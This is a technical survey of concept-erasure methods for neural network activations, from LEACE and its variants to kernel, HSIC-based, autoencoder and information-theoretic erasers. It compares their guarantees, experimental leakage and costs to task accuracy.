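Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how well the classifier recognised the true professions of women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The proof doesn't rule this out, because linear guardedness only equalises the average activations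 of women and men overall, while the gap compares women and men within the same profession.

Less precise edits can distort conclusions about where a network uses a concept. Iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method, trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses and repeats. To erase part of speech from BERT's activations, it removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left the concept partly predictable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older method had its greatest effect on BERT's predictions at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. Because the older method removed hundreds of dimensions, its effect at layer 6 is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

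Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models. They fitted each layer's edit to activations already changed by the edits at earlier layers, since an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. The table gives the models' average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random edit removes a random subspace with as many dimensions as LEACE removes. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is an orthogonal projection that also satisfies AD = 0.

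| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL have the same proof of erasure, but SAL did far more damage. The proof covers only how completely the edit removes the concept for linear readers, not how selective the edit is. An experiment with SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

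LEACE may exaggerate it too. After the edit, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token. Losing parts of speech would not by itself stop a model from using frequencies, so I suspect the edits also disrupted unrelated computation. This may be partly because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection, can make activations longer. In early runs they grew at some layers until the model produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever total variance would otherwise increase, which still satisfies AD = 0.

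### Equal means with different distributions

Suppose that activations have a single entry. In class A it is −1 or +1, and in class B it is −3 or +3, with equal probability in each case. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the guarantee already holds and LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. But the absolute value still identifies the class, since it is always 1 in class A and 3 in class B.

A small MLP can compute that absolute value with two hidden units, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a language model's layers contain thousands of such units. To stop every possible reader, an edit would have to achieve nonlinear guardedness, which requires the whole distribution of activations to be the same in both classes.

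The example also shows that a guarantee about linear predictors is weaker than it may seem. A threshold on a linear score can still do better than chance if it is chosen for accuracy. The rule "class B if x is greater than 2", for instance, classifies three of the four values correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A logistic regression trained to minimise log loss would give each class a probability of one half for all four values, as the theorem implies.

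### Recovery by a later classifier

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that when a concept is erased from activations and a linear classifier is then trained on them for some other task, its predictions can still depend on the concept. Researchers often train classifiers this way on the assumption that erasure rules out such dependence.

It holds for a task with two possible answers, under certain conditions. Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs "positive" or "negative" by applying a threshold to a linear score, and someone tries to guess gender from the output. They can at best assign one gender to each answer, so their guess is also a linear threshold on the original activation. If no such threshold predicts gender, then gender can't be predicted from the sentiment labels either. But this requires guardedness against thresholds,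 which equal class means do not provide, as the rule "x greater than 2" shows.

The argument fails when the classifier has more than two answers. For example, activations could form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left clusters and absent in the other two. If the clusters are symmetric and equally common, both classes have their mean at the centre, so linear guardedness holds. A classifier trained to choose among four answers could have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The answer with the highest score then identifies the quadrant, and therefore whether the concept is present. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is a linear function of the activation.

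Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's activations for biographies, after an earlier linear method had removed gender. They trained classifiers to reveal gender through their choice of answer, and four to eight possible answers were enough to recover it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked much less gender information than the original activations contained. The experiment therefore shows that recovery is possible, but not that a typical classifier will do it. The result still matters for language models, because their final layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens in the same way.

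### New data

Because LEACE estimates the class means from a sample, a linear classifier can exploit whatever difference between the true means the edit missed.

Haijun He and colleagues estimate the size of this remainder in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. For a concept with a strong signal, the squared distance left between the class means, measured in whitened coordinates, is about

(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p))

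where d is the number of entries in the activation, n is the sample size and p is the share of examples that have the concept. The strength of the original signal does not appear in the formula. They measure how well a classifier could exploit the remainder by AUROC, its chance of ranking an example with the concept above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. For 768 entries and a balanced sample of 10,000, their approximation gives a ceiling of about 0.65, and for a million examples it gives about 0.52. A real classifier would do worse, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from data of its own.

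Their measurements on photographs are consistent with this. They took activations from four image models for faces in the CelebA dataset and erased one labelled attribute at a time. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit the edit scored exactly 0.5, but the edit's construction guarantees that score, so it isn't evidence of safety. On new people, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, and MLPs averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. For these attributes, sampling error was a small problem compared with the information that the guarantee doesn't cover.

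### What remains within each task label

The same study identifies a gap that more data would not close. A hospital might share activations from a model of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It might also want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube. In CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, about 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with about 11% of those without.

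Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for images without one, whether or not they show a tube. Then its average over any group of images is the fraction with a pneumothorax, which is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so no such score can exist once LEACE has erased the tube.

The theorem of Haijun He and colleagues generalises this. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of images with the task label among those with and without the concept, and let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores with and without the task label. If a score's average depends only on the task label, then the averages for the two concept groups differ by

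(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Guardedness makes this product zero, so either the task and the concept are unrelated, or the average score doesn't depend on the task label. When the task and the concept are related, an edit therefore can't achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each task label unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. A similar proof covers edits that make the whole activation independent of the concept, so a more powerful eraser with the same goal would face the same conflict.

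Even when the task is unrelated to the concept, LEACE isn't guaranteed to erase the concept among both healthy and sick patients. It removes one direction for a concept with two values, but the concept may lie along a different direction in each group. Some of it then remains in at least one group.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, deliberately preserves the part of the association that follows from the diagnosis. It computes the cross-covariance between activation and concept separately within each task label, which gives two vectors, δ₀ and δ₁. It then applies the LEACE formula with these vectors as the columns of D. The result is still one affine map, and applying it to a new image doesn't require knowing the diagnosis.

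To test both edits, the researchers fitted them on some patients, trained attackers on others and measured the results on a third group. The table gives AUROC for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The attackers in the third and fourth rows are given the diagnosis, and they are scored only on comparisons between images with the same diagnosis. The strongest attacker is either logistic regression or an MLP, whichever did better on validation data.

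| Measurement | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, strongest attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube overall, strongest attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The LEACE release would have passed a conventional audit. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so an attack that reaches 0.804 seems to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still often tell who had a tube. In the same audit, the task-conditional edit would have appeared to leak more than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within a diagnosis and the task-conditional edit preserved much more of the linear signal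 for pneumothorax.

Much of the leakage in this table falls outside the scope of the theorem, which concerns linear readers. The strongest attackers were usually MLPs, which neither edit is designed to stop. Sampling error also contributes, especially among images without a pneumothorax, where each fit of the task-conditional edit used only about 100 tubes. To isolate the leakage that the theorem predicts, the researchers fitted the edits to the released images themselves. Logistic regression then scored 0.564 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional edit. The linear leak is real but small in this dataset, and LEACE did more harm by damaging linear detection of pneumothorax.

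The face experiments covered 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, each with a task, such as smiling, and a concept to hide, such as high cheekbones. The difference π₁ − π₀ ranged in size from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four image models, and at least 91.5% of the original leakage above chance remained. Among the most strongly related third of pairs, the task-conditional edit reduced the main part of the task loss by about two thirds. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the researchers' preset test once they corrected for running twelve tests. For weakly related pairs, the task-conditional edit was slightly worse than LEACE, since it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. These results support the task-conditional edit only when task and concept are strongly related.

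Another variant subtracts the difference between the class means directly, which requires each example's label when the edit runs. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is the smallest possible change that removes all covariance with the concept. But when Haijun He and colleagues tried a published method of this kind on the X-rays, it made tubes easier to detect within a diagnosis, raising an MLP's score from 0.877 to 0.944. Much of the average difference between patients with and without tubes comes from the diagnosis. Subtracting all of it from patients who share a diagnosis therefore overcorrects, which creates a new difference between those who had a tube and those who didn't.

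### Other goals for an affine edit

An affine edit can protect a task explicitly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which adds to LEACE the condition that the edit must leave the covariance between the activation and the task label unchanged. SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE but projects onto a different subspace. In the two-entry example, if the covariance with the task label is (1, 1), SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

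The output still depends only on x₂, so a retrained classifier gains nothing from the change. On the X-rays, Haijun He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers scored within 0.009 of each other after SPLINCE and LEACE. SPLINCE could help when the classifier's weights are fixed, but it still faces the conflict over task labels, because it achieves guardedness overall and is designed to preserve the task signal.

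Steering needs an edit that puts a concept in as well as taking one out, and the same mathematics applies. To make activations of class A resemble those of class B, one can add the difference between the class means. *Representation Surgery* proves that this is the smallest affine change that makes the means agree. It leaves the covariances as they were, so the paper also derives an edit that matches both:

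g(h) = μ_B + T(h − μ_A), with T = C_A^(−1/2) (C_A^(1/2) C_B C_A^(1/2))^(1/2) C_A^(−1/2)

With a single entry, T is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the earlier example it equals 3, so the edit turns −1 and +1 into −3 and +3, and class A becomes indistinguishable from class B. Adding the difference in means would have changed nothing, because that difference is zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that, for normally distributed activations in general, adding a fixed vector is the best way to map one class onto another only if their covariances are equal, and that otherwise the full affine map is necessary.

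Matching covariances is enough for normal distributions because the mean and covariance determine them completely. Other distributions can share a mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose a third class takes the value 0 half the time and −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for class A, so covariance matching would leave class A unchanged. The absolute value would still distinguish the two classes.

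To steer a model, researchers often erase a behaviour by projecting out a direction s, where s is the difference between the mean activations with and without the behaviour, scaled to length 1. *MidSteer* proves that this is a special case of LEACE. When C is the identity matrix and μ is zero, LEACE's formula for two classes reduces to h − (s·h)s.

Doubling the subtracted part reverses the covariance with the concept instead of removing it, and this swaps the concept with its absence. The swap works in both directions, which is often unwanted. Gaintseva and colleagues, who developed MidSteer, tried to make an image generator draw motorcycles when asked for horses. The doubled edit did this, but it also turned requested motorcycles into horses. Their own edit requires instead that the source concept end up with the covariance that the target concept had before:

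g(h) = h + (δₜ − δₛ) · [δₛᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δₛᵀC⁻¹δₛ]

δₛ and δₜ are the cross-covariances for the source and the target. If δₜ is zero, the formula becomes LEACE. This edit turned horses into motorcycles and left motorcycles as they were. The motorcycle images' score for matching the word "motorcycle" was 70.7 both before and after the edit, compared with 53.3 for the doubled LEACE edit.

Because the edit is affine, users can merge it into the preceding weight matrix, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Users can also train a low-rank affine edit on the model's outputs, but then no formula of this kind shows what the edit removes.

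The optimality proof applies to MidSteer at its standard strength of 1. When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2, the toxicity score fell furthest at a strength of 5, from 0.371 to 0.281, while helpfulness and scores on unrelated concepts held steady. But at that strength the edit adds five times the difference between the two covariances, so it no longer meets the condition for which they proved it optimal, and the evidence that it works comes from the experiment.

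## Kernel and neural-network erasure

LEACE prevents only linear readers from recovering the concept. To stop every reader, a property called nonlinear guardedness, an edit has to make the activation statistically independent of the concept. Researchers have tried to achieve this independence with kernels and with neural networks. Their erasers stop many readers that can still recover the concept after an affine edit, but nobody has proved that a trained eraser achieves independence on activations from real models.

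### Erasure in a kernel's feature space

A kernel K(h, h′) measures the similarity of two activations, h and h′. It equals the dot product Φ(h)·Φ(h′), where Φ turns each activation into a longer list of numbers called features. For activations with two entries, x₁ and x₂, the kernel (h·h′)² has the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². A linear classifier on these features is a quadratic classifier of the original activation.

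Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used this to extend linear erasure to nonlinear readers. They set up a game between a classifier θ and an eraser P:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yᵢ, θ·PΦ(hᵢ))

The classifier learns to predict the concept label yᵢ from the features, and the eraser learns to raise the classifier's loss by projecting out one direction of the feature space. Training alternates gradient steps between the two. An exact solution would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the researchers approximated each kernel with 1,024 features.

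The game produces a projection in feature space, but a network's next layer needs an ordinary activation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained an MLP, f, to imitate the projection, by minimising

‖PΦ(h) − Φ(f(h))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(h))‖²

The first term pushes the features of the MLP's output towards the projected features. The second penalises anything that remains along the erased direction. An auditor therefore has to check the MLP, because it performs the edit and the projection is only its training target.

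The main experiment erased gender from GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with over 99% accuracy. The table shows their percentage accuracy after the edit, when guessing would score about 50. Each figure is an average over several settings of the eraser's kernel, such as the width of a Gaussian.

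| Eraser's kernel | Reader with the same kernel and settings | Reader with the same type of kernel, other settings | MLP reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | (no settings) | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 49 | 97 |

The erasers gave partial protection against a reader with the same kernel and almost none against other nonlinear readers. The sigmoid eraser's result is weaker than it looks, because a sigmoid reader scored 49% after every eraser in the table, including the linear one. Combining several kernels in one eraser did not help against the MLP either.

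The edits did little damage elsewhere. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's activations for biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 76.9% to 74.2% after erasure with a Gaussian kernel. All the erasers cut the score by about half on a test of how strongly men's and women's names are associated with science and art, and the linear one did as well as the others.

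### Why protection did not transfer between kernels

An eraser that uses only the feature x² would remove nothing from the two classes on which covariance matching failed, because the average of x² is 1 in both. One class has the values −1 and +1, and the other has 0, −√2 and +√2. The average of x⁴ is 1 in the first class and 2 in the second, so a reader with the feature x⁴ can still tell them apart.

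A more complicated kernel does not necessarily include the features of a simpler one. The kernel (h·h′)² gives h and −h identical features, so an eraser that uses it cannot detect a difference in sign that a linear reader would detect. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the quadratic features include the linear ones if every activation has a fixed coordinate, such as an extra entry equal to 1.

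The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/σ²) has infinitely many features, and if the edited activations had exactly the same average features in every class, no reader could recover the concept. The experiment was far from meeting this condition. The eraser used a 1,024-feature approximation of the kernel, the MLP only approximated the projection, and a reader with the same Gaussian kernel still scored 69%.

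Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attribute the failure to the order of the steps. Projecting out a direction after computing the features protects only against linear readers of those features, so a nonlinear reader may still recover the concept. An eraser that aims at independence has to apply the kernel to the output of the edit, because later readers take that output as their input.

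### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

To measure dependence in the output, Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It uses one kernel for activations, with features Φ, and another for concept labels, with features Ψ:

HSIC(h, c) = ‖Cov(Φ(h), Ψ(c))‖²

This is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of the activation and every feature of the label. Researchers estimate it from n examples without listing the features:

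HSIC estimate = (1/n²) · trace(KJLJ), with J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

The matrix K holds the similarity of every pair of activations, L holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and J subtracts averages.

When the concept has two values, the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let labels have similarity 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of examples with the concept. Then

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖m₁ − m₀‖²

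where m₁ and m₀ are the average features of the two classes. With a linear kernel, the features are the activation itself, so HSIC is zero exactly when the two classes have the same average activation, which is the condition LEACE meets. A linear kernel detects only linear relationships, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains.

*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) defines a kernel as characteristic if two distributions have the same average features only when they are identical. The Gaussian kernel has this property. If HSIC is zero with such a kernel, both classes have the same average features and therefore the same distribution of activations, so the activation is independent of the concept. For other kinds of variables, *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (2015)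 shows that zero HSIC implies independence if each of the two kernels is characteristic on its own variable.

In the earlier example, the two classes have equal means but different spreads, with values of −1 and +1 in one class and −3 and +3 in the other. HSIC is 0 with a linear kernel and about 0.10 with a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 4.

The result about independence applies to the population value of HSIC, which is the value for the whole distribution rather than for a sample. The estimate above is biased and is usually slightly above zero even for independent variables, so a small estimate can mean either independence or weak dependence. HSIC also depends on scale. If an encoder divided the four numbers in the example by 10, the estimate would fall from 0.10 to about 0.00014, although the class would be just as easy to read. Akbari and colleagues therefore normalise the encoder's output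 before measuring HSIC.

### Obliviator's two-step loop

Obliviator, the eraser of Akbari and colleagues, alternates between training a small neural network and solving an eigenvalue problem. In round i, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units turns its input hᵢ into a code z. It trains to minimise

HSIC(z, c) − a·HSIC(z, h) − b·HSIC(z, hᵢ) − t·HSIC(z, y)

The first term removes the concept c. The others reward the code for staying dependent on the original activation h, on the input to the current round and on the task label y. The constants a, b and t set their weights. Without task labels, the last term drops out.

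The second step looks for functions of z that have the highest covariance with h, hᵢ and y, and zero covariance with the concept under the chosen kernels. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round, which is meant to make useful information easier for the next encoder to find. The first step sums all dependence into a single score, so the encoder may discard weak signals that the task needs.

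The loop matters because training a single encoder without the second step did not fully erase gender. When Akbari and colleagues tried this with one or four hidden layers, accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated.

### The cost of erasure, round by round

Because Obliviator works gradually, the researchers could measure concept accuracy and task accuracy after each round and plot one against the other. The resulting plot, which they call a utility-erasure curve, shows how much task accuracy is lost for each further reduction in leakage.

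The researchers tested Obliviator on three datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The two DIAL datasets contain tweets in African-American or Standard American English, which serve as a rough proxy for race. The task in one is to predict the tweet's sentiment, and in the other, whether it mentions another user. On all three datasets, after Obliviator was applied, the best classifier for predicting gender or race from the activations was close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. With the best of five earlier methods, accuracy remained 8 to 12 percentage points above that level on BERT's original activations, and 12 to 14 points above it when BERT had first been fine-tuned for the task. Obliviator also had the highest task accuracy at each level of leakage.

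How much erasure reduces task accuracy depends on how closely the task and the concept are related in the data. In a controlled version of the sentiment experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the complementary share among sad tweets. The activations came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The table gives sentiment accuracy, in percent, when erasure does not use sentiment labels.

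| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | After reducing accuracy on race to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. Part of the loss would remain even with perfect estimates. Suppose the population has the 80% split, so that 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other. If a predictor knows every tweet's true sentiment but must answer "happy" equally often for both dialects, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 60%, and it can be right at most 70% of the time overall.

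The loss of accuracy also depends on the language model. On Bias in Bios, erasure with task labels reduced accuracy only slightly on activations from DeepSeek, a model with 7 billion parameters, but much more on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that a steep curve reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession, and does not necessarily show that the two are linked in the world.

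Their experiments also show that an auditor can miss information that remains in the codes. After they trained the single encoder with four hidden layers, MLP readers scored no better than chance on gender, which would ordinarily count as success. But a support vector machine (a classifier that can use a kernel) with a narrow Gaussian kernel scored about 80% on the same codes. When the researchers then applied the second step of their loop to the codes, the MLPs reached a similar score. The codes had contained the information all along, but the MLPs had been hard to train on them. The main results therefore report the highest score from three MLPs and seven support vector machines.

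Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. They show what an HSIC of zero would mean, but training minimises an approximate estimate on a finite sample, and there is no proof that it reaches zero.

### An autoencoder that receives the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced the loop with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an activation and the other rebuilds it. The encoder computes a code z = e(h). The decoder receives both the code and the concept label, and returns d(z, c). The two train together on

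mean of ‖h − d(e(h), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(h), c)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises dependence between the code and the concept. The decoder gets the concept separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. In the main experiments, both networks are two-layer MLPs and the code has 512 entries.

Simai and colleagues replace Obliviator's terms for keeping useful information with reconstruction. They argue that the HSIC between a code and its activation is a poor measure of how much information the code retains. For example, shrinking a code loses no information but can bring its HSIC arbitrarily close to zero. They still use HSIC to remove the concept, because removal depends only on whether HSIC is zero. They scale every code to the same length so that shrinking cannot make removal look successful when it isn't.

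The table compares profession accuracy on Bias in Bios at roughly equal gender accuracy, all in percent. Always guessing "male" gives 53.7% gender accuracy. The two figures for Obliviator are approximate and are for its versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder does not use those labels during erasure.

| Language model | Gender | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
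|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

These gains are large, although the comparison for Llama stops well short of full erasure. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each configuration, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. The autoencoder is also 1.8 to 2.8 times faster over full training runs without task labels.

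### What the theorem proves

The theorem behind the autoencoder describes an idealised activation h = f(u, c), where c is the concept and u stands for everything else. It assumes that u and c are independent, and that f never produces the same activation from two different pairs of u and c. Then, if

1. the decoder reconstructs every activation exactly, and
2. the code z is independent of the concept,

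the information that the code retains about the activation is

I(h; z) = H(h | c) = H(u)

Here H(h | c) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. No other code computed from h that is independent of the concept can retain more information about h. Simai and colleagues call this combination of independence and maximal retention perfect nonlinear guardedness.

The proof is short. A code that is computed from h and independent of c satisfies

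I(h; z) = H(h | c) − H(h | z, c)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the activation given both the code and the concept. It can't be negative, so H(h | c) is the most any such code can retain. If the decoder reconstructs h exactly from z and c, the last term is zero and the code reaches this maximum.

The theorem assumes independence, which by itself means that no reader can recover the concept. It then shows that a code that also allows perfect reconstruction loses no more information than necessary. It does not show that training produces such a code. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the training problem is not convex and uses estimates from finite samples.

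The paper proves a bound on the error in recovering u when reconstruction is imperfect. If changing h by a small amount changes the recovered u by at most L times as much, a mean squared reconstruction error of ε implies a mean squared error in u of at most L²ε. The bound limits how much of the other content the autoencoder loses, but not how much of the concept leaks.

The assumption that u and c are independent is also hard to satisfy. In an experiment on toxic text, a classifier given only the topic of a prompt could predict toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. No edit could therefore remove all information about toxicity from those activations and keep the topic intact.

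To see what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues generated artificial data in which the concept depended on one of three hidden variables. As they increased the dependence, an MLP probe still could not recover the concept from the code. The code preserved the two unrelated variables but gradually lost the related one. The researchers also used the decoder to convert activations to a different concept value. A probe classified every conversion as successful at every level of dependence, even though the mean squared error against the correct converted activation rose from 0.011 to 0.206. They could compute this error because they had generated the data. The conversions were still useful, since leaving the activation unchanged gave an error of about 1.5.

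### How close training came to independence

Simai and colleagues tested their codes with several kinds of classifier. On Bias in Bios, a four-layer MLP, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On the DIAL mention task, where guessing gives 50.1%, the MLP recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, the support vector machine with 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. An audit using only the MLP would therefore have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier found.

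They also tested independence directly on data the autoencoder had not seen. A permutation test computes HSIC, recomputes it many times with the concept labels shuffled, and checks whether the original value is unusually high. If the code is independent of the concept, the test should reject independence in about one sample out of 20 at the 5% level they used, whatever the sample size. The table counts rejections in 20 separate samples.

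| Activations | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, both DIAL tasks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Code, mentions task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Code, sentiment task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The codes are therefore not independent of race. The remaining dependence is small, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on one task and 84 on the other. An audit with 1,000 examples would have missed it, but one with 5,000 would probably have detected it.

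A weak probe can also make an edit look more effective than it is. Simai and colleagues tried to make a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters less likely to produce toxic text by changing its activations with the affine map that matches means and covariances. New probes then predicted the original toxicity label with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%. When the researchers undid the map with its inverse before probing, accuracy was 84.9%. An invertible map can't destroy information, so the lower score only showed that the information had become harder to extract. When the autoencoder replaced the whole activation instead, probes scored 77.1%, and there was no inverse to apply.

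Returning the autoencoder's output to a running model is harder than testing it outside one. One can decode every code with the same concept value c′, which gives an activation that depends only on the code. With this replacement at Qwen's final layer, the model stopped producing usable text: perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept caused similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. The researchers therefore steered with

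g(h) = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

This edit keeps the original activation and adds only the difference between two decoded versions. The model stayed fluent, but the erasure theorem no longer applies because the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains and may still carry the concept.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much an eraser could preserve even with complete knowledge of the data. If an erased version z of the activation h reveals nothing about the concept, then

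I(z; h) ≤ H(h | c)

This is the same maximum as in the autoencoder's theorem. It also gives a minimum for leakage, based on earlier work on privacy. An edit that retains u bits about the activation must leak at least u − H(h | c) bits about the concept.

Their perfect eraser reaches the maximum in a simple case. Suppose there are only four possible activations, all equally common. Group A always has h₁ or h₂, and group B always has h₃ or h₄. The eraser sends h₁ and h₃ to one output, and h₂ and h₄ to another. Both groups now produce each output half the time, so the group can't be inferred from the output. The output still preserves one bit of information, namely which of the group's two activations was present, and this is all the activation contained besides the group.

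In general, this works if the probabilities in one group are a rearrangement of those in the other, because each activation then has a partner with the same probability. Simai and colleagues' two conditions require this rearrangement for any finite set of activations, since a code that permits exact reconstruction must match the activations in each group one to one.

If the probabilities differ, a perfect eraser has to add randomness. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 within group A, while h₃ and h₄ remain equally likely within group B. The eraser can treat group B as before. In group A, it always sends h₂ to the second output, and it sends h₁ to the first output with probability 5/7 and to the second with probability 2/7. Erasure is still perfect because both groups produce each output half the time. But in group A, the second output can now come from either activation,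 so the eraser retains about 0.70 bits on average, while the upper bound is 0.94.

For larger sets, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common output distribution and look for the random assignment that preserves the most information. Finding the best assignment is computationally intractable, so they use a fast approximation. The approximation can preserve less information, but the proof of erasure still holds because it requires only that every group have the same output distribution.

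The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the set of possible activations is finite, that their probabilities are known, and that no activation occurs in more than one group. On artificial data that met these conditions, the eraser reached the theoretical maximum when the groups' probabilities matched. For GloVe vectors and OpenAI text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. The eraser leaked less information than the methods they compared it with, but the guarantee of perfect erasure does not apply to estimated distributions.

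The bound also counts information regardless of whether anyone can use it. If all activations in each group are equally common, any one-to-one pairing between the groups, even a random one, gives the same number of bits. A random pairing might match a nurse in one group with an engineer in the other. Someone with a complete lookup table could recover whatever information the output retained, but a network's later layers probably couldn't use it.

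### What an auditor has to check

The table compares the nonlinear methods with LEACE. The last column matters because an edit inside a network has to return an activation that the next layer can process. An eraser that produces a new kind of representation may still be suitable for sharing data or training a classifier.

| Method | What the proof covers | What an auditor must check | Output usable by the next layer |
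|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Every linear reader, on the data used for fitting | Class averages on new data; nonlinear readers | Yes |
| Kernelised erasure | Nothing about the MLP that performs the edit | Readers with other kernels and settings, and MLPs | Yes, approximately |
| Obliviator | Every reader, if population HSIC is zero | HSIC on new data; several kinds of reader; task accuracy | No, it returns a new code |
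| Conditional autoencoder | Every reader and maximum retention, if reconstruction and independence are perfect | The same, plus reconstruction error and whether other content is related to the concept | Only through the decoder |
| Perfect eraser for finite sets | Every reader, if the distributions are known exactly | The estimated distributions; overlap between groups; how the eraser pairs activations | Only if the outputs are valid activations |

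Some researchers now report linear and nonlinear leakage separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares erasers at equal linear leakage, then measures nonlinear leakage with an MLP. It presents its main results as better task preservation and does not claim complete erasure.

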